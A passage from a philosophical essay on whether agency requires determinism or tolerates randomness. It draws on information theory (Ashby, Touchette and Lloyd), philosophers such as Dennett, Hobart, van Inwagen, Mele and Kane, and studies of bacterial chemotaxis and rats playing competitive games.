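- **The random responder** ignores the disturbance and picks one of the four responses with equal probability. All four outcomes are equally likely.

To compare them, we need a measure of how far the responses depend on the disturbances. Mutual information, written I(d; r), is the amount by which knowing one of two variables reduces uncertainty about the other, as *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* (2012) defines it. In symbols,

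I(d; r) = H(d) − H(d | r),

where H(d) is the entropy of the disturbance and H(d | r) is the average uncertainty about the disturbance that remains for someone who knows the response. The disturbance has 2 bits of entropy. Someone who sees the matching responder play 3 knows that the disturbance was 1, so no uncertainty remains, and the mutual information is 2 bits. The moves of the other two responders reveal nothing about the disturbance, so their mutual information is 0.

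| Responder | Entropy of response | Mutual information with disturbance | Entropy of outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| Constant | 0 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |
| Random | 2 bits | 0 bits | 2 bits |

The last column follows from a general limit. Learning the response can't increase an observer's average uncertainty about the outcome, so H(outcome) ≥ H(outcome | r). For any given response, each disturbance leads to a different outcome, so being uncertain about the outcome is the same as being uncertain about the disturbance, and H(outcome | r) = H(d | r). By the definition of mutual information, H(d | r) = H(d) − I(d; r). Therefore

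H(outcome) ≥ H(d) − I(d; r).

The matching responder reaches its limit of 2 − 2 = 0 bits. For the other two, the limit is 2 bits, which is also the maximum entropy of four outcomes. A responder who sees only whether the disturbance is odd or even has at most 1 bit of mutual information with it. If this responder plays 0 against even numbers and 3 against odd ones, the outcome is always 0 or 2, with 1 bit of entropy.

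Mutual information can't be greater than the entropy of the response, so the outcome must have at least H(d) − H(r) bits of entropy. This is Ashby's law of requisite variety. A responder that has to deal with four disturbances needs four different responses. Those responses must also depend on the disturbance. The random responder has as much variety as the matching one, but any part of a response that the disturbance does not determine does nothing to steady the outcome.

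The limit depends on the table. If the responder had a fifth move that always produced 0, it could play that move every time and would need no information. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, Touchette and Lloyd proved a general version of the limit that allows for such moves. They showed that each bit a controller gathers by observing a system can remove at most one bit of entropy beyond what the best controller could remove without observing it. Their simplest example is a switch that may be up or down, which the controller can either flip or leave alone. A controller that can't see the switch can't reduce the uncertainty about its position, but a controller that can see it gets one bit of information, which is enough to put the switch up every time.

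This also applies when the system under control is deterministic. Touchette and Lloyd showed that if a system follows a chaotic rule in which small errors grow at each step, a controller limited to chaotic adjustments must take in information at least as fast as the errors grow. If every error doubles, for example, the controller needs at least 1 bit per step. *Open Problems on Information and Feedback Controlled Systems* mentions a similar limit in biology, where the number of signalling events in a cell limits how closely the cell can control the number of its molecules.

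Ashby's game shows why Kapelko's ideal agent seems both predictable and unpredictable. An observer who sees only the responses cannot tell the matching responder from the random one, because both have 2 bits of uncertainty per round. An observer who also sees the disturbances can predict the matching responder's every response, and one who knows the goal can predict the outcome without seeing the disturbances or the responses. None of this depends on whether the world is deterministic. If radioactive decay generated the disturbances by chance, the matching responder would still produce 0 every time.

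A steady outcome is not enough for success, because a responder that always produced 3 would leave no uncertainty about the outcome even if the goal were a different number. Touchette and Lloyd therefore treat the ability to limit entropy as necessary but not sufficient for control.

Empowerment, a quantity in Kapelko's theory, supports this answer better than his appeal to history does. He thinks agents seek empowerment, which is the maximum possible mutual information between their actions and the later state of the world. An agent has more of it when it has many options and each option has a predictable result. In Ashby's game, a responder who sees the disturbance can bring about any of the four outcomes at will, which is 2 bits of empowerment. A responder who can't see it has none, since every response leaves all four outcomes equally likely. An agent's influence therefore depends partly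 on its actions having predictable results.

### Predicting the win but not the moves

Kapelko's first step also leaves out who is predicting. An observer who knows an optimiser's goal still has to work out the best way to reach it, and may not be able to. Arbital's article *Vingean uncertainty* gives the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its programmers knew that it would try to win, but they could not predict each of its moves. If they had been able to, they could have played as well as it did by making those moves themselves. Similarly, a beginner who plays a chess master can be almost sure of losing but have very little idea how.

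A beginner can be much less certain about the next move than about the result. If they think that twenty legal moves are equally likely, they have about 4.3 bits of uncertainty about the next move. If they give the master a 95 per cent chance of winning and ignore draws, they have only about 0.3 bits of uncertainty about the result.

Arbital illustrates this with an imaginary chess player called RandomBlue. Before each of its moves, you estimate the probability that Deep Blue would make each legal move in that position, and RandomBlue picks a move at random with those probabilities. You are exactly as uncertain about RandomBlue's next move as about Deep Blue's, but you expect to do much better against RandomBlue. If Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has probably found something you missed and your prospects are worse than you thought, whereas an unlikely move by RandomBlue is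 probably a blunder.

The unpredictability here comes from the observer's limits. Someone with unlimited computing power who knew Deep Blue's program and the position could calculate its moves. Arbital also notes an exception for very simple games in which people already know the best play. For example, an adult playing noughts and crosses against a perfect opponent may foresee every move.

### Is agency only in the eye of the observer?

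Some people go further and suggest that a system seems to be an agent only as long as we can't predict it. Familiar experiences support this. People shout at a computer that keeps doing something inexplicable, while the programmer who understands the fault sees only a bug. Someone who has learned to anticipate everything an opponent does in a video game may start to feel they are playing against the machine. By extension, a being that could predict all human behaviour might see no agents among us.

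One objection is that coin tosses are unpredictable, yet nobody takes a coin for an agent. Defenders of the suggestion can answer that we understand coins well enough to know the odds, and that things seem like agents only when we have no useful model of them at all. But the examples that seem most convincing often involve a different kind of regularity. A tornado that kept turning towards you however you tried to escape would seem to have a mind of its own because you could predict where it would end up.

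Another possible explanation for the video-game example is that the predictable opponent looks mechanical because they fail to adjust, usually making the same mistake again and again. An opponent who predictably finds the right reply to every attack looks skilful. Similarly, a programmer may fully understand the rule a simulated creature uses to search for food and still see it go round obstacles to reach the food.

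Dennett developed this last reply by imagining Martians who can predict everything people do from physics alone. He accepted that they would not need to think of us as having beliefs or desires. But he argued in *The intentional stance* that they would be missing "something perfectly objective". They would miss patterns in human behaviour that people can describe, and use to make predictions, only by treating one another as having beliefs and goals.

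Dennett, in *True Believers*, contrasts two views of belief. On one, having a belief is like having a virus, an internal fact that observers can guess at well or badly. On the other, it is more like having style, which depends on interpretation. He wanted to keep something of both. According to *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, he held that belief is an objective phenomenon, but that an observer can detect it only by using a certain strategy of prediction and seeing how well it works.

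Ashby's game gives a simple example of what the Martians would miss. Suppose the disturbance is 2 and the matching responder plays 2. A Martian could predict both moves from the positions of the particles. But whether or not anyone can predict the actual move, the responder, like the gun that follows its target, would also have matched any other disturbance. So what people know may affect how much agency they see in a system, but it doesn't affect how the system's responses relate to its goal.

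### The best policy can be deterministic

We have a mathematical reason to expect ideal agents to look determined. Suppose the woman would catch her train nine times in ten if she walked through the park and six times in ten if she took a tram. If she tosses a fair coin to choose between them, her chance of catching the train is 75 per cent. Changing the odds of the toss gives a different weighted average of 90 and 60 per cent, but never one above 90, so she can do no better than walk every time.

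The same reasoning works for a long series of choices. In a finite Markov decision process, there are finitely many situations and actions, the agent always knows its situation s, and that situation together with its action a fixes the probability of each next situation s′. The agent tries to maximise its expected total reward, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ that is less than 1. If V(s) is the highest expected total that any policy can achieve from situation s, then the value of taking action a now and acting optimally afterwards is

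Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′),

where R is the immediate reward, P is the probability of each next situation, and the sum runs over all of them. Choosing at random among actions is worth only the average of their Q-values. So a policy that always takes one action with the highest Q-value in each situation is at least as good as any other. Every problem of this kind therefore has a deterministic optimal policy.

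Similarly, Touchette and Lloyd proved that a controller that acts without observing the system never removes more entropy with a random mixture of actions than with the best single action.

A deterministic policy gives a single action for each situation. An agent can follow one in a world that is not deterministic, because the probabilities P may come from chance. Its behaviour can also be varied. The matching responder in Ashby's game follows a deterministic policy, and its moves are as varied as the disturbances. The theorem assumes that the agent knows its situation and has no opponent who adapts to its policy. When either assumption fails, a random policy does better in some problems.

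### Buridan's ass

The theorem guarantees that at least one deterministic policy is optimal, but others may be equally good. In one example, a hungry ass stands halfway between two identical bales of hay. It has no reason to prefer either bale, so it stays put and starves. Philosophers call this example Buridan's ass, after the fourteenth-century philosopher Jean Buridan, although it does not appear in his surviving works. Aristotle had already mentioned a man who is equally hungry and thirsty and stands between food and drink.

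If each bale is worth 10 to the ass and starving is worth 0, then going left, going right and choosing randomly between them are all optimal. The ass's choice can therefore have any entropy from 0 to 1 bit without making the ass worse off. Always going left would work as well as tossing a coin. But the ass would starve if it stood still, so a rational animal needs some way to choose between equally good options.

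The computer scientist Leslie Lamport pointed out a difficulty for deterministic animals, such as an ass choosing between two bales of hay. Suppose the ass's position after one minute depends continuously on where it starts, so that a small change in the start makes only a small change in the end. If it starts next to either bale, it will still be there after a minute. Some starting position in between must then leave it in the middle after a minute. The same argument applies to any length of time, so the ass can't be sure to decide by a fixed deadline. In practice this is rarely a problem, because usually very few starting positions cause a long delay.

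Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz argued in his *Theodicy* (1710) that the ass's predicament could never arise, because no plane through the middle of the ass could divide the universe into two exactly similar halves. Some difference, inside the animal or outside it, would always move it one way, even if neither the ass nor anyone watching could detect it.

### When there is only one sensible option

Usually one option is better than the rest. If an agent sees this and reliably takes the best option, it may seem to have no real choice. Leibniz replied that reasons "incline without necessitating". A woman who wants to catch a train and sees that she is late will certainly hurry, but her hurrying is not necessary, because there is no contradiction in the idea of her strolling instead.

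This distinction is sound, but it does not answer the worry about determinism. Determinism implies only that the earlier state and the laws rule out the alternatives, which can be true even if the alternatives are not contradictory. Leibniz accepted that everything people do is settled in advance, and he even called the soul a kind of spiritual automaton. His distinction shows that acting on the best reason is not logical compulsion, but if determinism is true, the woman still has only one possible future.

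Harry Frankfurt described a stronger kind of constraint, which he called volitional necessity, in *The Importance of What We Care About* (1982). Martin Luther is supposed to have said, when ordered to take back his teachings, that he could do no other. Luther had the strength to say the words, but on Frankfurt's account, a person in this position can't bring himself to act differently because of what he cares about, and he does not want to overcome this inability. An addict who hates his craving also can't resist it, but he experiences it as something that defeats him. Frankfurt thought that a necessity that comes from a person's own cares can make him more himself.

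Susan Wolf argued in *Asymmetrical Freedom* (1980) that being determined to act well is compatible with responsibility but being determined to act badly is not, because responsibility requires the ability to act on good reasons. If someone does the right thing for the right reasons, it does not matter whether they could have done wrong. We praise a gentle man when we say that he couldn't hurt a fly. But if a deprived childhood has left someone unable to see or act on the reasons against stealing, his inability to do otherwise is an excuse.

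Wolf's asymmetry concerns praise and blame, and it does not carry over to agency. The thief who can't see why he shouldn't steal still plans, watches for the owner and runs when he hears a door, so he acts for a purpose as plainly as the gentle man does. But Wolf's attention to why only one option remains does carry over. In a round with a disturbance of 0, the matching and constant responders both play 0, but only the matching responder would have changed its move if the disturbance had changed. Similarly, the woman runs past the bus stop because she sees that running is quicker, and she would have taken the bus if one had been waiting. Having only one sensible option does not make her less of an agent if she takes it because it is sensible.

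An agency incompatibilist can agree with all of this but hold that having only one option worth taking is different from having only one possible option. On this view, the woman could sit down on the pavement even though she has no reason to, and her friend can predict that she won't because the friend knows what she wants. If determinism is true, however, the state of the world that morning had already ruled out her sitting down. Predictability is therefore compatible with agency, because it can come from what an agent prefers among several open futures, but determinism leaves only one future open.

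Luther is a harder case for incompatibilists, since on Frankfurt's description he couldn't take back his teachings. They can reply that he still had the power to pause or to choose different words, or that he could have recanted but was certain not to. Compatibilists will then ask what the power to do something pointless, such as sitting down on the pavement, adds to the woman's running. Incompatibilists answer that if she couldn't stop, her running would be something that happens to her rather than something she does.

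## Why is purely random behaviour not agency?

If the woman running for her train is not really acting because only one future is open to her, adding a second by chance does not help. Suppose a chance event in her brain, like a coin toss, either sends her on to the station or sits her down on the pavement. Sitting down would then be no more her own doing than a hiccup. Philosophers have long used cases like this against incompatibilists, and some have concluded that acting requires determinism.

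### Hume, Hobart and Ayer

David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that actions are over in a moment, so we can credit or blame a person for an action only if it came from something lasting in them, such as their character. On his view, a murderer would be as innocent after the murder as on the day he was born if nothing in him caused it.

Hobart (1934), in *Free Will as Involving Determination and Inconceivable Without It*, turned this into an argument about what makes an act someone's own. (Hobart was the pen name of the American philosopher Dickinson S. Miller.) In outline, it runs:

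1. A decision is mine only so far as it comes from what I am, including what I prefer and care about.
2. So far as a decision is undetermined, it does not come from what I am.
3. Therefore, so far as a decision is undetermined, it is not mine.

Hobart wrote that an undetermined decision might as well have come from "a freakish demon" that threw it into the person's mind. It would be as if the person's legs suddenly carried them somewhere they did not want to go.

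Some believers in undetermined free will answer that the self stands back from its motives and chooses between them. Hobart compared them to German villagers who listened to their pastor explain how a steam locomotive worked and then asked him to confirm that there was a horse inside. He thought that adding an inner self left the same question of why that self chooses as it does. Either its preference determines the choice, or the choice comes from nowhere.

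A. J. Ayer put the argument as a dilemma in *Freedom and Necessity* (1954, reprinted in Watson's 1982 collection *Free Will*). If it is an accident that I choose as I do, it would be irrational to hold me responsible. If it is not an accident, my choice presumably has a causal explanation, which leads back to determinism. It doesn't help to say that my choice depends on a character that I formed, because we can ask whether it was an accident that I made myself this sort of person. Ayer added that when we cannot know what a man will do, we regard him as a lunatic rather than a moral agent.

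The first half of Ayer's dilemma is about responsibility, and he even allowed that someone who acts by pure chance may be free, so Hobart's version is more relevant to agency. The second half needs more argument, because an event can have a causal explanation without being determined. If a drug cures nine patients in ten, and which nine is a matter of chance, the drug still explains why a particular patient recovered. Ayer himself mentioned that scientists sometimes have to be content with statistical laws. A choice could therefore be neither an accident nor determined.

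Hobart's second premise has the same gap. It is true of purely random behaviour, which is independent of the agent's situation and goals. But if, nine times in ten, a demon gave a man the decision his reasons favoured, it would be taking account of what he cares about.

Random behaviour is not agency because it doesn't depend on anything the agent wants or perceives, and determinism alone would not fix this. Suppose a man's legs carry him off at random moments. If a pseudo-random number generator in his brain set the timing instead, each episode would be determined but as foreign to him as before.

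### Replaying the same moment

Peter van Inwagen believes that free will exists and that determinism would rule it out, but he calls it a mystery because indeterminism seems to rule it out too. *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012) quotes the thought experiment he used to show this second conflict. Alice is deciding whether to lie, and nothing determines what she will do. God then returns the universe to exactly its state before her decision and lets it run again, a thousand times.

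In van Inwagen's example, Alice lies in some of the replays and tells the truth in others. After about a hundred replays, she has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times. After about a thousand, she has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times. The share of lies is settling near a half, though it could equally settle near 30 per cent. Anyone watching would become convinced that what Alice does in the next replay is a matter of chance. But the next replay starts from the same state as her original decision, so her original decision must have been a matter of chance too.

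Buchak, in *Free Acts and Chance*, points out that most critics of this argument have accepted that Alice's lie has a definite probability and denied only that this makes it unfree. She thinks they concede too much. The argument relies on the law of large numbers to show that the share of lies will settle down, but that law applies only to repeated events that already have a fixed probability. It works for a biased coin because we assume that the coin has a definite chance of landing heads. Applying it to Alice's choice assumes that the choice also has a fixed probability, which is what van Inwagen was trying to establish.

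Without this assumption, the share of replays in which Alice lies might never settle. Buchak imagines that Alice lies in the first replay, tells the truth in the next 9, lies in the next 90, tells the truth in the next 900, and so on. She has lied in 10 per cent of the first 10 replays, 91 per cent of the first 100 and about 9 per cent of the first 1,000, and the share keeps swinging. Pruss (2022), in *The replay argument against agential control*, also treats a settled share as only one of three possible results.

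Buchak cites an argument by the philosopher Alan Hájek that quantum mechanics allows free acts to have no probability. The theory gives the probability of each result if someone makes a certain measurement, but no probability that the person will choose to make it. Buchak accepts that this is controversial.

Her objection to the replay argument is sound, but it does little to explain how the lie is Alice's doing. If Alice's choices across replays have no stable frequency, they depend on her reasons no more than a coin toss does. Some choices may well have a probability, however. If Alice tells the truth in nine replays out of ten because she has better reasons to, we still need to know whether that makes her honesty an accident.

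### Mele's problem of luck

The philosopher Alfred Mele gives a version of the worry that does not depend on frequencies. Bob has agreed to toss a coin at noon to start a football game. A gambler who has bet that the toss will happen at 12:02 offers him fifty dollars to delay it. Bob judges it best to keep his agreement, but he is tempted. At noon he decides to cheat and pretends to search his pockets for the coin. If his decision was undetermined, there is another possible world, with the same laws and exactly the same past up to noon, in which he decides to toss the coin on time.

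Bob has the same character, beliefs and strength of will in both worlds, and has thought about the offer in the same way. So nothing about him explains why he cheats in one and not in the other, and the difference seems to be just luck. Mele calls this the problem of present luck. Buchak's reply does not address this problem, because the problem requires only two possible worlds, not a long series of replays.

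*Have Compatibilists Solved the Luck Problem for Libertarians?* lists other things that might have happened at noon, such as Bob starting to sing "America the Beautiful" or to dance a jig with the coin in his hand. If the past and the laws of nature really left these open, and one of them happened, it would be hard to see it as something Bob did for a reason. But he had a reason to cheat, because he wanted the fifty dollars. Even if it was luck that he cheated instead of tossing the coin on time, it doesn't follow that he didn't act, or that he had no purpose in pretending to look for the coin.

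### Control without determinism, and determinism without control

These arguments all suggest that chance takes away an agent's control. Dennett argued in 1984 that determinism does not by itself give an agent control either, and Babcock and McShea follow him. Their example is a gambler whose throw determines how the dice fall but who cannot control the number. If she learned to throw sixes at will, she would gain control, although her throws would be no more determined than before.

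An ordinary thrower lacks control because the result depends on differences in her movements that are far too small for her to adjust. So whether a result is determined and whether she controls it are separate questions, and all four combinations are possible:

| | She controls the result | She does not control it |
|---|---|---|
| Determined | She places the die with the six facing up | She throws the die in a deterministic world |
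| Undetermined | She asks for a six from a machine that gives the number requested nine times in ten, and otherwise a number picked by chance | She throws a die whose fall depends on radioactive decay |

Control in the lower left-hand box is imperfect, as most control is. Babcock and McShea note that control comes in degrees. For example, a driver controls a minivan less well than a Porsche.

Ayer's essay similarly contrasts a kleptomaniac with an ordinary thief. The kleptomaniac would steal no matter what he resolved to do, but the thief would not have stolen if he had resolved not to. Even if earlier causes determined both thefts, only the thief's resolution controlled what he did.

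This also shows a limit of the replay experiment. If God replayed a throw of the dice a thousand times in a deterministic world, the same numbers would come up every time, but the thrower would still have no control over them. A replay keeps everything about the agent the same, so it can't show what would happen if something about her were different. To find out whether Alice's reasons control whether she lies, we would have to change them. If she lies in 30 per cent of the replays, but in only 1 per cent once she has promised a friend to be honest, then her promise has a good deal of control over whether she lies.

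Mele could reply that, with Alice's reasons held fixed, nothing about her controls whether she lies in any given replay. That is true, but determinism would not give her that control either. It would only make every replay come out the same, as it does with the dice.

### Trying to do two things at once

Robert Kane, a leading defender of undetermined free will, tried to show that whichever outcome occurs can be the agent's own doing. In his best-known example, a businesswoman is hurrying to an important meeting when she sees someone being attacked in an alley. She feels she ought to stop and get help, but she also wants to go on for the sake of her career. Kane proposed that she tries to do both, and that the conflict between the two efforts creates indeterminism in her brain, so that nothing determines in advance which will succeed. Whether she stops or goes on, she succeeds in something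 she was trying to do.

Kane supported this with cases in which someone makes a single effort. Suppose a man swings his arm at a glass table to break it, and chance events in his nerves could weaken the blow. If the glass breaks, he can't excuse himself by saying that it might not have. He broke it, even though his success was undetermined.

People can sensibly try to do two incompatible things when they aren't sure that either attempt will work, as when someone applies for two jobs but can accept only one. The businesswoman's case is stranger because her second effort is the main obstacle to her first.

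Suppose her conscience is much stronger, so that she has a 0.9 probability of stopping. In a thousand replays, she stops about 900 times and goes on about 100 times. If she is making both efforts, she does something she was trying to do in every replay, including the hundred or so where she goes on. Neither outcome is then like having her legs run away with her, so Kane's reply works as well here as it does at even odds.

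Kane's reply is less helpful if the agent is making only one effort. Bob might have a 0.9 probability of tossing the coin on time, and be trying to keep his agreement while merely feeling tempted by the money. If he keeps it, he has succeeded at what he was trying to do, like the man with the table. If he cheats, he is more like a dart player who usually hits the board but has just missed it without trying to. To count the cheating as Bob's own act, Kane would have to say that Bob was also trying to cheat, and it's doubtful that people make a second effort whenever they have some reason to do something else. Kane did not need to claim that they do, because he thought that only certain decisions in which a person is torn have to be undetermined.

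Mele argued in *Free Will and Luck* that accounts like Kane's leave the problem of luck in place, and the book's reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews found this convincing. The two businesswomen in worlds with the same past make the same two efforts, so it still seems to be luck that one stops and the other doesn't. Kane accepted that indeterminism reduces an agent's control over what she is trying to do. But the luck lies in which of two acts she performs, so it is a serious objection to the claim that she deserves praise for stopping and a much weaker one to the claim that she acted.

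### Chance weighted by reasons

Another reply, which does not require the double effort, is that an agent's reasons make some options more probable than others without determining which one she will choose. If Bob's respect for his agreement is much stronger than his wish for fifty dollars, he may have a 0.9 probability of tossing the coin on time. If the gambler had offered five thousand dollars, the probability might have been 0.5.

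The mutual information between an agent's reasons and her choices measures how far such choices depend on those reasons. If she faces many choices between two options, her reasons favour each option half the time, and she always takes the favoured one, the mutual information is 1 bit. If she tosses a fair coin instead, it is 0, as it is for the random responder in Ashby's game. If she takes the favoured option with a probability of 0.9, someone who knows her reasons still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty about each choice, so the mutual information is about 0.53 bits. Her choices then depend on her reasons less than if she always followed them, but far more than if she tossed a coin.

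A follower of Hobart can describe this agent differently. Someone who did what her reasons favoured 80 per cent of the time, and flipped a fair coin the rest of the time, would also take the favoured option in nine cases out of ten. On this description, a coin flip settles a fifth of her decisions, and the other four-fifths are hers because her reasons determine them. This fits Hobart's argument well, since he said that undetermined decisions fail to be one's own "in proportion" as they are undetermined.

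We can't tell from the frequencies alone which description is right. The coin-tossing agent uses two processes, and her reasons play no part in the decisions she makes by coin. The other agent may use just one, in which her reasons affect the probabilities every time. If so, we have no grounds for singling out a fifth of her decisions and saying that her reasons played no part in them.

The hard case is the one time in ten when Bob cheats. His wish for the money explains why he cheated, and it would have had less effect if the sum had been smaller. But nothing explains why he cheated on this occasion instead of keeping his agreement, as he would have in nine replays out of ten. This explanation won't satisfy people who think an agent must control which of the two he does. Shabo presses their objection in *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, arguing that believers in undetermined free will can't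 plausibly distinguish the actions they regard as free from openly randomised outcomes, which nobody would regard as free.

Bob clearly differs from a coin whose toss doesn't depend on his reasons. But someone could build a randomising device that detected his reasons and set its odds accordingly, and it would be harder to say what Bob had that the device lacked. This comparison may show that weighted chance is not enough for the kind of freedom that believers in free will want, but weighted chance would still differ from purely random behaviour, since the device would also respond to Bob's reasons.

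### The wandering bacterium

Babcock and McShea come close to denying that aimlessness counts against agency. Their example is the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, which swims in straight runs separated by random tumbles. In a food gradient, it makes longer runs when the concentration is higher and so drifts towards the food. Without a gradient, it still runs and tumbles but heads nowhere in particular. Babcock and McShea think it is more of an agent when it is wandering than when it is finding food, which is the opposite of what most people would expect.

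They hold that a bacterium has more agency without a food gradient than with one, because they define agency as control of the self by the self. The gradient is outside the bacterium and partly directs where it goes, which takes away some of its control over itself. Without the gradient, everything that drives the bacterium is inside it. They compare it to a person living beyond the reach of any state, who they say has more agency than a person subject to laws. Similarly, they hold that a dung beetle has more agency when an experimenter has covered its eyes than when it steers by the sky, even though it wanders with its eyes covered.

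Babcock and McShea's view separates agency from success, since the bacterium with the most agency starves. Their view also conflicts with that of Moreno and Mossio, who base agency on how an organism maintains itself. On that approach, the wandering bacterium's machinery is running without performing its function, so Babcock and McShea expect Moreno and Mossio to deny that the wandering is agency.

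Babcock and McShea accept the consequence as "a virtue we embrace". They think agency, like many other biological properties, benefits an organism most in moderation. An organism does well to give up some control to its surroundings in return for guidance. They deny that this contradicts their claim that all agents are goal-directed, because goal-directedness that comes from structures inside an organism gives it agency, while direction from outside reduces it.

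The defence is consistent, but it rests on the assumption that the bacterium gains whatever control the gradient loses. The defence's own dice example suggests otherwise, since a thrower does not gain control of the dice just because nobody else is directing them. If the bacterium's tumbles are random, the direction it faces after a tumble does not reliably reflect anything inside it. It does control its flagellum, the whip-like tail that propels it, but it also did so in the gradient. A gradient can guide the bacterium only because the bacterium has machinery for detecting food and responding to it; a grain of sand in the same water would not drift towards the food.

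Even on their account, though, the wandering bacterium is an agent because it contains layers of structure that control other parts of it, not because it moves at random. A speck of dust knocked about by water molecules may move just as aimlessly, but it has no such structure, so they would not call it an agent.

### From "not random" to "determined"

Van Inwagen named this family of arguments the *Mind* argument because versions of it appeared so often in the journal *Mind*. According to his summary in *Van Inwagen's Libertarianism*, its supporters conclude that free will entails determinism. The argument does show that randomness is not enough for agency. If a system's movements do not depend on its situation or its aims, the lack of a determining cause does not make them actions.

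To show that determinism is necessary, the argument must also assume that whatever is undetermined is random in this sense. A counterexample is a choice in which the agent has a 0.9 probability of taking the option her reasons better support. The choice is undetermined but still depends on her reasons. Hobart's reasoning allows for this more than his title suggests. He said he was not claiming that determinism is true, and he allowed for small undetermined swerves, which would reduce a person's authorship of her acts but not eliminate it.

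An incompatibilist can accept what Hobart said about demons and runaway legs and still believe that there are no agents in a deterministic world. Williamson (1988), in *Mechanism and Rationality*, holds that an action must be physically undetermined to be intelligible as something done for a purpose. He agrees that this is not enough, since merely undetermined actions would be no freer than the wanderings of a quantum particle, and missiles and clocks would not become agents if they turned out to be indeterministic. Other incompatibilists, such as Helen Steward, deny that an undetermined action has to be a matter of chance in any troubling sense.

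## When does randomness help an agent reach its goal?

During the Second World War, submarine captains sometimes threw dice to decide how sharply to turn, so that the enemy could not predict their next position. Neuringer and Jensen (2010) use this example in *Operant Variability and Voluntary Action* to show that random behaviour can serve a purpose. The captains still decided when to throw the dice and which turns were safe enough to consider. They left only the final choice of angle to the dice, because the enemy might have guessed any reason they had for preferring one.

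An agent that knows its situation and has no opponent who adapts can always do as well with a deterministic policy as with a random one. Randomness can help when an opponent adapts to the agent's choices, when the agent can't tell where it is, or when it has to search without knowing which way to look.

### Climbing by tumbling

The bacterium *E. coli* has several flagella, which rotate together as a bundle during a run. When one or more of them reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles, ending up facing in a more or less random direction. In 1972, Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed single cells with a tracking microscope and found that a run lasted about a second on average and a tumble about a tenth of a second.

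The bacterium can't sense which direction the food is in. It compares the concentration around it now with the concentration a few seconds ago, and if the concentration has risen, it tumbles less often. Berg and Brown found that runs towards higher concentrations became longer, while runs in the opposite direction lasted about as long as they did with no gradient.

A bacterium that tumbles at random can still climb a gradient if its upward runs last longer than its downward ones. Suppose it can move only up or down the gradient, at 20 micrometres per second, and each tumble is equally likely to leave it facing either way. If its upward runs last 1.5 seconds and its downward runs 1 second, an average pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres up and 20 down. The pair takes 2.7 seconds, including 0.2 seconds for two tumbles, so the bacterium climbs at about 3.7 micrometres per second. In a minute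 it climbs roughly a hundred times its own length. If it did not adjust its runs, it would on average make no progress.

The tumbles supply new directions, but these don't have to be random. On a flat surface, a bacterium that always turned 90 degrees left would go up, left, down and right in turn, and would still climb if its upward runs were the longest.

*The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* requires more for agency than climbing a gradient: an organism acts when it resolves a conflict between goals in a way that natural selection has not settled in advance. *E. coli* may qualify, since it has separate receptors for different substances and sometimes pauses when their signals compete. But if an organism "decided" without any decisive input from its surroundings, the paper would class the result as noise, not agency. This seems right about the direction a bacterium faces after a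 tumble, but it would be wrong about the whole climb, because every run depends on the food even though many of the turns are random.

### Hiding from an opponent

In the game of matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. One wins the stake if the coins match, and the other wins it if they differ. Suppose the player who wants them to differ shows heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent who notices can show heads every time, winning 60 per cent of the rounds and losing 40 per cent, so the first player loses an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of the stake per round. A player who shows heads with probability p can lose an average of up to |2p − 1| of the stake per round, which is zero only if p is one half.

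A 60–40 coin has 0.97 bits of entropy, so even a player who is almost as unpredictable as possible can lose steadily. Showing heads half the time is not enough either, because a player who alternates heads and tails will lose every round to an opponent who spots the pattern. To be safe, a player must also make each choice independently of the earlier ones.

In game theory, a player who randomises over the available actions is using a mixed strategy. *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game* points out that many studies of decision-making use tasks in which one action is always best, whereas a mixed strategy may be better in competition. But in matching pennies, choosing by the toss of a fair coin only guarantees that a player breaks even on average. The player would still only break even against an opponent who shows heads 60 per cent of the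 time, although a player who noticed the bias could win an average of 0.2 of the stake per round.

People sometimes resort to random choice too soon. *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure* found that the more players switched to random choice after losing, the less successful they were against both simulated and real opponents. Switching may still be a safe default against an opponent who is better at predicting.

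### Rats that stop outguessing

Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014), in *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, found that rats switch to choosing randomly when an opponent is too strong for them. On each trial, a rat chose a left or right port while a computer predicted its choice from its past behaviour. The rat could get a reward only if the prediction was wrong, so a rat that chose either port at random with equal probability would have earned a reward half the time.

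The researchers used three programs. The weakest exploited a rat's habits only if they were strong enough to pass a threshold. The second had no threshold, and the third used a machine-learning method that combines many weak trends into a strong prediction.

In their first session, twelve rats earned a reward on about 42 per cent of trials against the weakest program. Some later reached 60 per cent, far more than random choices would be likely to earn, so they must have learned to anticipate the program's predictions. When the researchers tested the third program on these rats' recorded choices, they found that the rats would have earned a reward on only 31 per cent of trials. But the rats that faced the third program earned rewards about as often as the others, because their choices contained fewer patterns.

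To test whether these rats had found a cleverer strategy or stopped using one, Tervo and colleagues changed the game without warning so that the sequence left-left-right always earned a reward. A rat that repeated it perfectly would get a reward on 33 per cent of trials, and one that chose at random would get a reward on about 16 per cent. By the third session, eight rats that had been playing the second program reached about 24 per cent, while sixteen that had been playing the third program were still at 14.5 per cent. These sixteen had produced the sequence by chance in the first session about as often as the others, but they did not learn from it.

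The randomness seems to be under the brain's control. The anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, is thought to hold an animal's model of how its environment works. When the researchers silenced it with a drug, rats playing the third program behaved as before, but rats playing the second became more variable, and their rewards rose from about 44 to 48 per cent. The researchers could also switch rats from one way of choosing to the other by changing the input to this region from cells that release noradrenaline. Strengthening the input stopped rats trained on the second program from finding the hidden sequence, while weakening it allowed rats trained on the third to find it.

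These brain experiments used only about five rats per group, but their results are consistent with one another. They also show a drawback of randomness. Ignoring the results of its own choices protects a rat from a strong opponent, but it also prevents the rat from noticing when the opponent has gone.

### Rewarding variety

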